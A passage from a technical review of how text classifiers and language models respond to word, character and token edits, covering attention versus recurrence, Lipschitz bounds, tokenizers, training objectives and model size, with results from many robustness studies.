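| Most influential, similar | 78 | 50 | 53 | 95 | 75 |

BERT has the lower rate in every row. With only 100 texts, the seven-point gap for synonyms on MultiNLI could be chance, but the gaps of 20 points or more are too large for that. Pretraining can't explain the whole difference, because the unpretrained BERT was less accurate than the LSTM on clean text but still more robust to the strongest attacks. It did worse than the LSTM when the attack replaced the word that received the least attention, which is an exception to the paper's claim that self-attentive models consistently do better.

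The bigger problem is that many of the edits changed or obscured the text's sentiment. Hsieh and colleagues showed crowd workers Yelp reviews edited by the "most influential, similar" attack, with three workers per text. The workers' answers matched the original label only 68.8% of the time for the edits that fooled BERT and 52.1% for those that fooled the LSTM, which is close to guessing. Without the similarity rule, the figure for BERT was 64.6%, and one edit turned praise for a pizzeria into "a such never a nice treat".

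If every wrong answer came from an edit that reversed the sentiment, the confirmed success rates would be roughly 50% × 0.688 = 34% for BERT and 78% × 0.521 = 41% for the LSTM, a gap of 7 points instead of 28. If the bad edits instead left workers guessing, only 38% of the edits against BERT and 4% of those against the LSTM would be valid. The confirmed rates would then be 19% and 3%, making the LSTM appear more robust. Both pairs of rates are lower bounds because the search stops at its first flip. The experiment therefore can't show which model is more robust to edits that keep the label.

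Hsieh and colleagues also measured the relative change in the models' embeddings under the same attack, ‖z − z′‖/‖z‖, where z comes from the original sentence and z′ from the edited one. It averaged 0.56 for BERT and 0.83 for the LSTM. In plots of individual sentences, the change was confined to a few tokens after BERT's first layer and spread to more tokens in later layers. These results fit their account, but the attack chose different edits for each model, and the relative change also depends on the size of any component that a model's embeddings share.

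Their argument about recurrent networks is also incomplete. In a simple recurrent network, each state is a function of A x_i + B z_{i−1}, which combines the current word with the previous state, so changing one word alters every later state. Changing one word also alters every output of attention, through the value path, but by a different amount. If B halves a difference at each step of the recurrent network, only about 0.1% of it is left ten words later.

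Later comparisons used artificial tasks in which the input is a string of bits and sensitivity is how often flipping one bit changes the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs when both fitted the training data almost perfectly. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found no clear difference between the two in experiments with noisy data. It is therefore doubtful that attention generally makes a model less sensitive than recurrence does.

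### What the residual path keeps and attention spreads

A toy encoder makes the division of labour visible. Take 50 tokens and let each layer replace every token's vector with the average of that vector and the mean of all 50:

x_i ← ½·x_i + ½·mean.

The first half is the residual path, and the second is attention with equal weights. Now change one token by 1 and follow the difference:

| After layer | Change at the edited token | Change at each other token | Euclidean length over all tokens |
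|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.015 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.1425 | 0.0175 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.0202 | 0.0200 | 0.14 |

The changes always add up to 1, because averaging redistributes the change without altering its total. After L layers, the residual path alone has kept (½)ᴸ of the change at the edited token, which is 0.125 for three layers. Attention has added 0.0175 to every token, including the edited one, so the edited token's total change is 0.125 + 0.0175 = 0.1425. Without the residual path, a single layer would give all 50 tokens a change of 0.02, and later layers would have no information about which word the edit had replaced.

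The classification token is one of the 49 unedited tokens, so its change grows from 0 towards 0.02 while the change at the edited token falls. A distance measured over the whole text also falls throughout, even though more of the edit is reaching the vector that determines the label.

Real encoders mix tokens much less than the toy encoder does. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split each output of an attention block exactly into a part from the token itself and a part from all the other tokens. The mixing ratio is the length of the second part divided by the sum of both lengths. Earlier work had assumed a ratio of about 50%, as in the toy encoder. On Wikipedia text, the average ratio was 18.8% in pretrained BERT and 16.2% in RoBERTa.

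Attention weights alone would suggest 97% for BERT, because a token typically puts little of its weight on itself. The ratio is so much lower for several reasons:

- The residual connection adds the token's full input vector, and the attention output is short in comparison. Even before normalisation, this brings BERT's ratio down to 22.3%.
- The value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors, on average to 0.88 of their length in BERT.
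- The heads often put large weights on tokens with short value vectors, so much of the attention carries little content.
- Normalisation's learned scales favour the residual part, which lowers the ratio from 22.3% to 18.8%.

If the toy encoder mixed at 18.8%, the edited token would keep a change of 0.54 after three layers, and every other token would have a change of 0.009. After twelve layers, these values would be 0.10 and 0.018. So the change can stay concentrated at the edited word for most of the network and still reach the classification token. This fits Brunner and colleagues' finding that a trained map could identify most words from BERT's top layer.

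Individual tokens in BERT varied widely around the average, with ratios from 1.3% to 61.3%. Mixing was stronger in early layers than in late ones, and stronger in small models, with a ratio of 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the large one. In the standard BERT, rare words mixed less than common ones, so a rare replacement word probably keeps more of its own vector. This relationship disappeared or reversed in most of the smaller versions. Kobayashi and colleagues did not include the feed-forward sublayers. The ratio is also only a rough guide to how a difference spreads, because it compares the lengths of vectors and ignores their directions.

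### Normalisation before or after the sublayer

Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean from each of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. For a small difference between two versions of a vector, this has four effects:

1. Any part of the difference that adds the same amount to every number disappears.
2. So does any part that only stretches the vector around its mean.
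3. The rest shrinks or grows with the division by the standard deviation.
4. The learned scales then weight some dimensions more than others. The learned shift cancels, because both versions receive it.

BERT normalises after adding the sublayer's output, as norm(x + f(x)), whereas ModernBERT normalises only the sublayer's input, as x + f(norm(x)). Attention receives normalised vectors in both designs, but only BERT normalises the residual copy of an edit after each sublayer.

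Suppose the vector at the edited token starts with a standard deviation of 1, and each of 24 sublayers (two in each of twelve layers) adds an output with a standard deviation of 0.5 that is unrelated to everything before it. If normalisation comes after each addition, the sum has a standard deviation of √1.25 before it is normalised, so each sublayer divides the residual copy of the original vector by about 1.12. After all 24, 7% of the copy is left. If normalisation comes before each sublayer, the residual copy keeps its full size, but the whole vector grows to a standard deviation of √(1 + 24 × 0.25) = 2.65, so the copy's standard deviation is 38% of the vector's.

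This calculation ignores the learned scales and assumes that sublayer outputs are unrelated to their inputs, which isn't true after training. It also covers only the copy at the edited token, while the label depends on what reaches the classification token. The calculation explains why equal edits can produce different layer curves in the two designs, but it doesn't predict which design's labels flip less often.

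### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A global Lipschitz constant would limit how much attention can amplify a difference between any two inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that ordinary dot-product attention has no such constant. To see why, let three tokens be the single numbers 0, R and −R, and let the score of two tokens be their product.

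The three tokens are the numbers 0, R and −R. The first token is 0, so all its scores are 0, its attention weights are equal and its output is the mean, 0. If the first token moves slightly above 0, its score with R rises and its score with −R falls, so the output moves towards R. The output's rate of change is the variance of the three numbers plus the first token's weight on itself, 2R²/3 + 1/3. This is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Because R can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant bounds the rate for all inputs. The large rates come from the edited token's own query, whose effect grows with the spread of the tokens it attends to.

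Limiting the size of the inputs solves the problem in principle. Any continuously differentiable function, attention included, has a Lipschitz constant on a ball of fixed radius. Normalisation keeps attention's inputs within such a ball, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that a model's possible inputs are finite in number anyway. For n tokens of length at most R, Castin and colleagues proved that the constant of one attention head is at most

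√3·‖W‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where ‖W‖ and ‖A‖ are the largest stretch factors of the two matrices. For fixed R, this grows with the square root of the text's length.

The value path alone can produce this growth. If every token put all its attention weight on the edited token, each of the n outputs would move by WΔ, and the total change across the text would have Euclidean length √n·‖WΔ‖. If every token spread its attention equally, each output would move by only WΔ/n, and the total would be ‖WΔ‖/√n. For a text of 100 tokens, the total is 10‖WΔ‖ in the first case and 0.1‖WΔ‖ in the second.

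Castin and colleagues also measured local constants, which apply to very small changes around one input. They passed extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news reports through BERT, and the constant grew roughly with the fourth root of the length. Quadrupling the length therefore raised it by about 40%, whereas the worst case doubles. For inputs they built to be difficult, the constant did grow with the square root of the length. In pretrained GPT-2 it could grow even faster, apparently because longer texts had longer token vectors. All these constants cover the case where every token changes in the most harmful direction, so they put an upper limit on the effect of a small one-token change but don't predict its size.

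*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a local bound that uses the attention weights. The part of the bound due to changed scores is close to zero when a token's attention is nearly all on one token or spread evenly over very many, and largest when two tokens share the attention equally. The part due to changed values rises from 1 for even attention to √n when all n tokens attend to the same one. A head in which every token attends to the same one can therefore be barely affected by changed scores and still pass on any change in that token's content.

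Yudin and colleagues tested their bound on image transformers but not on text models. It was much tighter than earlier bounds. Training that pushed the weights towards the two extremes raised accuracy under one gradient-based attack from 13.1% to 18.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

### Multiplying the bounds

We can bound a whole encoder by combining the bounds of its parts. Luo and colleagues prove the two rules needed: the Lipschitz constant of one function applied after another is at most the product of their constants, and the constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. In a residual connection, x + h(x), the x term has a constant of 1, so if h has constant L, the sum has a constant of at most 1 + L. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses this result to bound a transformer.

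Even if no sublayer could stretch a difference (L = 1), each would contribute a factor of 2 to the bound. With two sublayers per layer, the factor is 4 for each layer and 4¹², or about 16.8 million, for twelve layers. The classification example at the start had a guarantee against shifts of the final hidden state up to length 2.0. Under this bound, the guarantee would cover input changes only up to about 0.0000001, far less than the distance between any two words.

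Reaching the bound would require every sublayer to turn the difference into another one of equal length and add it in exactly the same direction. Smaller or less aligned contributions give very different totals:

| Length of the sublayer's contribution, relative to the difference | Direction | Factor per sublayer | Factor after 24 sublayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same | 2 | 16.8 million |
| 1 | at right angles | 1.41 | 4,096 |
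| 0.2 | the same | 1.2 | 79 |
| 0.2 | at right angles | 1.02 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | opposite | 0.8 | 0.005 |

The toy encoder shows the same gap between a bound and a typical edit. If each layer adds the mean to every token without halving the result, a change that affects all 50 tokens equally doubles at each layer. Three layers therefore have a Lipschitz constant of 8, and this change grows by that full factor. The same three layers increase the length of a one-token change, measured over the whole text, only from 1 to 1.5.

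These factors leave out normalisation, which can make the worst case even worse. If the numbers in a vector are almost identical, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. *Semantic Smoothing* treats layer normalisation as having a Lipschitz constant, which is correct if the implementation adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the root. The constant is then roughly the largest learned scale divided by √ε. Common implementations of BERT set ε to 10⁻¹², so a single normalisation step could magnify a change by a factor of about a million, although the hidden states of real text are far from the nearly identical values this would require.

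### Training with an enforced bound

A model can also be designed to have a low bound. Kim and colleagues proposed computing attention scores from the squared distance between query and key instead of their dot product. With the same matrix for queries and keys, this attention has a global Lipschitz constant for any text length n, though the bound grows slightly faster than √n.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, went further and kept a bound on the whole transformer throughout training. They made four changes:

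- After every training step, they limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector.
- They replaced x + h(x) with a weighted average, (N − 1)/N·x + 1/N·h(x), where N is the number of layers. If h has a constant of at most 1, so does the average, and the factors of 2 disappear.
- They divided attention scores by the dimension of the queries and keys instead of its square root.
- They removed layer normalisation.

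The cost in accuracy was high. The table shows models with 145 million parameters trained to predict the next token of internet text:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| Tightly constrained | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| Loosely constrained | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| Most loosely constrained | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

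The constrained transformer matched the ordinary one only with four times the training data and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The averaged residual connection keeps the bound low only while the matrices and hidden states stay small, and Newhouse and colleagues could not get good accuracy under that restriction. A much smaller model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, so the trade-off between accuracy and the bound depends on the size of the model and the task. In February 2026, *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* still described such guarantees as challenging to enforce.

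The bound of 10²⁶⁴ multiplies worst cases that never occurred together, so it doesn't mean that the model is unstable in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest hidden activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer.

A low bound does not prove robustness either, because scaling down the label scores lowers both the bound and the margins. In the same study, however, two small image classifiers both had about 45% clean accuracy but had bounds of 15 and 7,619, and the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as attacks grew stronger. Newhouse and colleagues did not run this test on their transformers, so it remains unknown whether enforcing a bound would lower a text classifier's flip rate.

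## Comparing architectures apart from tokenizer, training objective and size

Studies usually compare classifiers by name, for example BERT against RoBERTa. Each name stands for a package of choices, and the architecture is often the part that differs least. The base-size versions of four common encoders compare as follows:

| | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA | DeBERTaV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | standard | standard | standard | separate vectors for content and position |
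| Objective | recover hidden words, judge whether passages are consecutive | recover hidden words | spot replaced tokens | spot replaced tokens |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 word pieces | 50,000 byte-based pieces | 30,000 word pieces | 128,000 pieces |
| Pretraining text | 16 GB | 160 GB | 16 GB | 160 GB |
| Parameters | 109 million | 124 million | about 110 million | 184 million |

BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain a difference in robustness between them. BERT and ELECTRA come closest to differing only in training objective. DeBERTaV3 differs from BERT in every row of the table.

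Ranking these models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Wang and Lin fine-tuned three of them on film-review sentences. Under TextFooler, accuracy fell to 6.6% for BERT, 7.8% for RoBERTa and 8.6% for DeBERTaV3. Under TextBugger, an attack that also misspells words, it fell to 28.1%, 31.5% and 39.7%, respectively. DeBERTaV3's lead under TextBugger could come from its attention mechanism, training objective, tokenizer, training data or 60 million or more extra parameters. It also had the highest clean accuracy, 95.2% against BERT's 91.5%.

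To attribute a difference to architecture, a comparison has to hold the following fixed:

- the pretraining text, and how many tokens of it each model reads
- the tokenizer
- the training objective
- the number of parameters
- the fine-tuning data and procedure, with several runs per model
- the list of edits, without those that change the correct label

The same list works for any other factor if the tester varies that factor and fixes the rest. Few studies of fine-tuned classifiers meet every condition, but several isolate one factor well.

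### An early ranking that changed with the edit

An early broad comparison shows how little a ranking of named models can settle. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, along with ELMo. XLNet is a transformer that learns to predict words in many different orders. ELMo is an older recurrent model that builds each word's vector from its characters. The five tasks were question classification, sentiment, named entities, sentence similarity and question answering, and there were seven kinds of character edit and seven of word edit. These are the scores on question classification for four of the fourteen, with at most one edit per text:

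| Model | No edit | Inserted letter | Common misspelling | Synonym | Reordered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 77.4 | 58.4 | 65.7 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 79.2 | 60.5 | 73.2 | 78.5 |
| XLNet | 92.0 | 78.1 | 61.5 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| ELMo | 84.8 | 80.4 | 61.9 | 75.1 | 62.9 |

ELMo is the weakest model on clean text, the best under three of these edits and by far the worst when words are swapped. The most robust model also depends on the number of edits. With one word edit per text, ELMo lost the least on average (7.3 points, against 8.0 for XLNet), but with up to four, XLNet did (12.9 points, against 13.2 for ELMo).

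Moradi and Samwald suggest that ELMo resists misspellings because its input is character-based, and that XLNet resists reordering because it was trained on many word orders. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't confirm the one for ELMo, because ELMo also differs from the other three models in size and in using recurrence instead of attention. The paper also suggests that pretraining on more text made RoBERTa and XLNet more robust to synonyms. ELMo fits this explanation poorly, because it had the smallest pretraining corpus of the four but has the highest score under synonyms in the table.

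Some of the gaps are also too small to interpret. The synonym scores come from 200 checked texts per dataset, so they are uncertain by about 6 points either way. The differences between ELMo, RoBERTa and XLNet fall within that range, though BERT's deficit is probably real.

XLNet's lead on reordered texts may partly reflect guesses about texts that people could not understand. Twenty people judged samples of the edited texts. Of those with edits that Moradi and Samwald expected to be harmless, such as typos and repeated words, 94% kept their meaning. Of those with deletions, synonyms, negations or reordering, taken together, only 39% still made sense and fitted the original label, and 49% no longer made sense. The researchers filtered or relabelled the texts with deletions, synonyms and negations before scoring the models, but not the reordered ones.

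### Measuring whether models decay alike

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) tests whether nine sentence-embedding models lose quality at the same rate, rather than ranking them. These models turn each sentence into one vector, as the encoder in TextFooler's similarity filter does. The main test, STS-B, ranks sentence pairs by the similarity of their vectors and correlates this ranking with human ratings.

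Tao and colleagues added noise at 13 rates from 0 to 50%. At a rate ε, word deletion removes each word with probability ε, and character noise replaces each character with a random one with probability ε. If ρ(ε) is a model's correlation with the human ratings at that rate, its decay curve is

c(ε) = ρ(ε) / ρ(0) ≈ A·exp(−kε) + (1 − A).

Here k is the decay rate and 1 − A is the share of quality that survives any amount of noise. For all nine models A was about 1, so the curve is close to exp(−kε). With k = 1.5, a model keeps 86% of its quality at 10% noise and 64% at 30%.

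Two further measures compare the models without fitting a curve. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of c(ε) across models divided by its mean, averaged over the noise rates. If three models keep 50%, 55% and 60% of their quality, the standard deviation is 5 points, the mean is 55% and the coefficient is 9%. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in responses that comes from differences between models rather than chance variation within one model. To estimate the chance variation, Tao and colleagues kept the model and the sentence pair fixed and drew new noise. Using the whole dataset's score instead would have made the result depend on the dataset's size, because averages over more pairs vary less.

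| Measure | Word deletion | Character noise |
|---|---|---|
| Quality kept at 10% noise | 87–89% | 51–63% |
| Decay rate k | 1.41–1.57 | 5.68–8.70 |
| Coefficient of variation of the curves | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Coefficient of variation of the decay rates | 4.3% | 13.1% |
| Intraclass correlation | 14% | 60% |

The nine models lose almost the same share of their quality when words are removed, but differ more when characters are changed. The coefficient of variation is 2.2% for word removal and 14.2% for character noise. This sixfold gap overstates the contrast because the coefficient divides by the quality that remains. If the standard deviation of the models' losses were 10% of the average loss under both kinds of noise, the coefficient would still be 1.4% where models keep 88% of their quality and 7.5% where they keep 57%. The decay rates avoid most of this effect, and their spread is about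 three times as large under character noise as under word removal.

The decay rate is only a rough summary under character noise. At 10% noise, the fitted rates imply that the models keep between 42% and 57% of their quality, but they actually kept 51% to 63%.

Eighteen decoder language models from nine families showed a similar but weaker pattern. Tao and colleagues measured how much the noise changed the models' next-token probabilities. The coefficient of variation was 2.0% under word deletion and 4.8% under character noise. Model identity explained only 0.7% of the variation under word deletion and 4.6% under character noise, so most of it came from the sentences and the noise.

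### How one wrong letter becomes three wrong tokens

Tao and colleagues trace the difference between the two kinds of noise to the tokenizer. When BERT's tokenizer meets a word that isn't in its vocabulary, it takes the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then the longest piece that matches what follows, and so on. Suppose a typo turns "superb" into "soperb", and the longest matching pieces are "so", "per" and "b":

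| Input | Word pieces | Changes to the token sequence | Single characters | Changes to the character sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | superb | none | s, u, p, e, r, b | none |
| soperb | so, per, b | 3 (one replaced, two added) | s, o, p, e, r, b | 1 |
| word deleted | nothing | 1 | nothing | 6 |

The model has learned an embedding for "superb" that reflects its use in praise. If the tokenizer splits the misspelling "soperb" into "so", "per" and "b", the embeddings of those pieces come from unrelated contexts, so the later layers have to infer "superb" from the combination. Another tokenizer might produce "sop" and "erb" instead, and its model would then have to infer the word from different embeddings.

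Token-edit distance counts the tokens that must be replaced, added or removed to turn one sequence into another. Across five tokenizers, a single character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The paper often cites a larger ratio, 4 to 10, which compares character and word noise at equal rates rather than single edits. In a text of 20 five-letter words, deleting 10% of words removes two on average, while replacing 10% of letters changes ten and damages about eight words. Much of the ratio therefore comes from the number of damaged words, and only part from how a tokenizer splits each one.

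Three further results support the role of the tokenizer, each with a weakness:

- Among models that share a tokenizer, the coefficient of variation under character noise fell from 14.2% to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. But models with the same tokenizer often share other features, and they can still differ. Two 110-million-parameter models built on BERT, bge-base and e5-base, had decay rates of 8.70 and 7.41.
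- Replacing characters in blocks of twelve instead of one by one halved the token-edit distance at the same noise rate, and the coefficient fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. Longer blocks also damage fewer words, however, so the overall harm fell as well.
- CANINE, an encoder that reads single characters, kept 70% of its quality at 10% character noise. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT kept 49% to 55% after the same training. All four kept 85% to 90% under word deletion. CANINE is the best control of the three, but its architecture and pretraining differ from BERT's too.

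The number of changed tokens doesn't fully explain how far an edit moves the sentence vector. At the same token-edit distance, a word edit moved the vector about three times as far as a character edit, presumably because deleting a word removes its meaning while misspelling it preserves some of it.

### Does the objective matter more than the architecture?

Tao and colleagues' strongest claim is that the training objective, not the architecture, makes models respond alike. They tested this on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT (which reuses the same weights in every layer), ELECTRA, DeBERTa, XLNet and the encoder half of T5. They measured all eight as pretrained, then trained each for 5,000 steps on the same 50,000 sentence pairs, in which the first sentence implies the second.

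The training was contrastive, which means that it teaches a model to recognise which sentences belong together. For a sentence a with partner b, the loss is

−log [ exp(cos(a, b)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(a, bⱼ)/τ) ],

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, the sum runs over the true partner and other candidates, and τ = 0.05 sharpens the comparison. The loss is low when a is much closer to its own partner than to any other candidate.

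| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rates under word deletion | 2.1–9.7 | 1.41–1.57 |
| Coefficient of variation, word deletion | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Coefficient of variation, character noise | 29.7% | 13.0% |

The differences under word deletion nearly vanished even though the architectures stayed the same, and the new decay rates match those of the nine models in the first test. So models with different architectures do not have to decay at different rates. This evidence is much more convincing than another ranking of named models because it compares each model with itself.

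The shared objective may not have caused the change, because all eight models also received the same data, and Tao and colleagues didn't try a second shared objective on the same pairs. The starting point also exaggerates the change. A pretrained encoder has never learned to represent a sentence's meaning in one vector, so its similarity scores are poor to begin with, and the 14.3% may reflect an unsuitable test more than an unstable encoder.

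Small differences between models also remain after training. With 20% of the words deleted, ELECTRA kept 72% of its quality and XLNet kept 77%, so ELECTRA's loss was about a fifth larger (28% compared with 23%).

The evidence doesn't show that the claim holds for fine-tuned classifiers. It concerns vectors, while a classifier's labels also depend on the head and the margin. The closest result comes from a test on news topics, in which the nine embedding models assigned each text to the topic with the nearest average vector. Their curves under word deletion again nearly coincided, with a coefficient of variation of 1.7%, but none of the models was fine-tuned on the topics.

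The other step is from random edits to searched ones, where models can still differ. On the SST2 film reviews, for example, Xu and colleagues' single-word attack succeeded more often against DistilBERT than against RoBERTa, even though the two models shared a task and labels. For classifiers, it is still a hypothesis that the training objective matters more than the architecture.

### Changing only the tokenizer

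*TokSuite* isolates the tokenizer's effect better than any comparison of existing models. Its 14 language models differ only in their tokenizers. They share their architecture, training data, number of training steps and initial weights, and any token they have in common starts with the same embedding. *TokSuite* measures robustness by the relative loss of accuracy on simple multiple-choice questions after native speakers edited them.

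On English text with typos, scanning errors and spacing mistakes, the loss ranged from 10% to 19%, so the choice of tokenizer alone can almost double it. TokenMonster was the most robust tokenizer. It has only 32,000 tokens and tends to split a word the same way wherever it appears. Its model was also less accurate on unedited questions.

Byte-level tokenization helped less than we would expect if broken words explained the losses. ByT5's tokenizer, which treats every byte as a token, had the smallest loss for English spelling and grammar errors, at 4%. On the noisier English texts it lost 14%, the same as GPT-2's tokenizer and close to the 15% average for all 14 tokenizers. The benchmark starts from only 40 general questions and two small technical sets, so small differences between tokenizers mean little.

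The design puts the byte model at a disadvantage because all 14 models read about 100 billion tokens, and a token covers less text in some tokenizers than in others. The ByT5 version saw about 100 GB of text, while the Gemma-2 version saw 471 GB. *TokSuite* retrained four models on equal amounts of text and concluded that the amount does not explain the differences in robustness.

Training can make up for part of a tokenizer's weakness:

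- *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes a small language model that saw words split in random ways during pretraining. Its accuracy on questions with keyboard errors rose from 29% to 41%, while overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 36.2%. The keyboard figures match 12 and 17 right answers out of 41, so the gain is encouraging but uncertain.
- In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), language models that had only been through pretraining produced incoherent text when their input was split into single characters. They coped after supervised instruction tuning, although the tokenizer had not changed.
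- Tao and colleagues fine-tuned language models to label news topics and film reviews, with and without noisy training texts. With 30% of characters replaced, noisy training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on film reviews from 55% to 74%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on news from 46% to 59%. They describe the cost on clean text as negligible, but in two of the four tests clean accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points.

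A different architecture can also remove the fixed vocabulary. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) combines a part that reads the bytes of each word with a part that works on whole words. On tasks where the hierarchical model and a tokenizer-based model had similar clean accuracy, the hierarchical model lost less accuracy when characters were missing or shuffled, and the tokenizer-based model lost three times as much on text in capitals. The architecture and the treatment of words changed together, so the results support the design as a whole but don't show which part made the difference.

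### When the tokenizer discards a word

Some tokenizers lose the edited word completely. Aluguvelly (2026) studied this in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, using ELECTRA-small and RoBERTa-large, both fine-tuned for the sentence-pair inference that MultiNLI tests. One edit replaced common words such as "man" or "running" with emoji. Another added a filler such as "tbh" or "no cap" to the end of the second sentence.

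ELECTRA's tokenizer has no entry for these emoji and replaces each with the same placeholder for unknown text, so the emoji for a man and a dog become identical input to the model. This happened in 93.6% of the edited examples, about three times per example. RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes, so it never needs a placeholder, but it splits each emoji into several pieces that gave the model little information about its meaning.

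Aluguvelly tried two repairs. Preprocessing turns emoji back into words and removes known fillers before the tokenizer runs. Augmentation adds informal versions of the training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions:

| Model and repair | Original | Emoji | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, none | 89.1 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| ELECTRA, augmentation | 89.4 | 84.7 | 89.4 |
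| ELECTRA, preprocessing | 89.1 | 88.7 | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA, both | 89.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa, none | 93.1 | 85.1 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa, augmentation | 92.9 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| RoBERTa, preprocessing | 93.0 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa, both | 93.0 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

Before any repair, emoji lowered both models' accuracy by about 8 points, but the repairs showed that the models have different weaknesses. Augmentation restored almost all of RoBERTa's lost accuracy because its byte pieces still identify the emoji, so the model could learn what they mean. It recovered only about half of ELECTRA's loss because ELECTRA's tokenizer deletes the emoji, and training cannot recover them.

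For RoBERTa on SNLI, preprocessing and augmentation work equally well on emoji, which doesn't support Aluguvelly's conclusion that preprocessing works better for both models and both datasets. But this result fits the explanation about lost information even better than a consistent advantage for preprocessing would.

The filler words lowered ELECTRA's score by 9.0 points and RoBERTa's by 3.4, although both tokenizers can represent them. Aluguvelly suggests that RoBERTa lost less because it had seen more informal text in pretraining. RoBERTa-large is also 25 times as big, so size could contribute to the difference. Preprocessing would probably do worse outside the experiment, because here it reversed the study's own list of replacements.

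### Does a larger model help?

The best evidence on size comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned decoder language models with a classification head in place of the output layer. One of the two model families, Pythia, uses the same pretraining data and a consistent design at every size, so comparing its models comes close to varying size alone. The classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, with at least three runs for each. The main attack, GCG, used gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of the text.

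On IMDb film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for the second family, Qwen2.5, were just as inconsistent, with larger models doing somewhat better on film reviews but not on spam. Howe and colleagues found similar patterns with random tokens and with a second search method.

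Increasing a model's size can improve robustness a lot on one task and not at all on another, even within one model family. Size helped more consistently during adversarial training, where larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become robust, though they used more computation. All of these attacks add text, and the results might differ for attacks that replace words.

The way a study scores robustness can also create an apparent effect of size. Kostić and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 3 above one billion parameters or thereabouts on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, before and after synonym replacement. With four answers per question, guessing gives 25%, which allows a correction for chance:

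| Gemma 3 | Original accuracy | Drop after synonyms | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 38.8% | 2.7 points | 0.80 |
| 4 billion | 57.2% | 5.7 points | 0.82 |
| 12 billion | 71.2% | 8.7 points | 0.81 |
| 27 billion | 76.5% | 9.5 points | 0.82 |

The models keep almost the same share of their above-chance accuracy at every size, even though the absolute drop more than triples from the smallest model to the largest. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that larger models are more fragile. On a set of clinical questions, by contrast, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters lost 4.0 points out of 50, while the 27-billion-parameter version lost 1.2.

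Other recent results on language models are just as mixed:

- In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typos in 20% of characters flipped 16.0% of decisions in a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% in one with 9 billion. The models come from different families, however, and the method of producing an answer mattered too. One 4-billion-parameter model flipped 10.7% of decisions when it answered with a single token and 14.9% when it wrote structured output.
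- The *TokSuite* researchers trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with one tokenizer, and their relative losses were 26%, 26% and 22%.
- Tao and colleagues found that character noise changed the next-token probabilities more in larger instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Their measure of divergence rose from 0.31 at 3 billion parameters to 0.36 at 72 billion.
- *LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear correlation between size and robustness to noisy questions.

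Models of equal size can differ more in robustness than models of different sizes. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), typos reduced accuracy nearly nine times as much for Qwen2-7B as for its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen2-7B had the best clean accuracy on the dataset. The ratio is imprecise because it comes from 500 texts and one random set of typos, but the result still shows that size and clean accuracy together can't replace a robustness test.

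### Encoders, decoders and the newest designs

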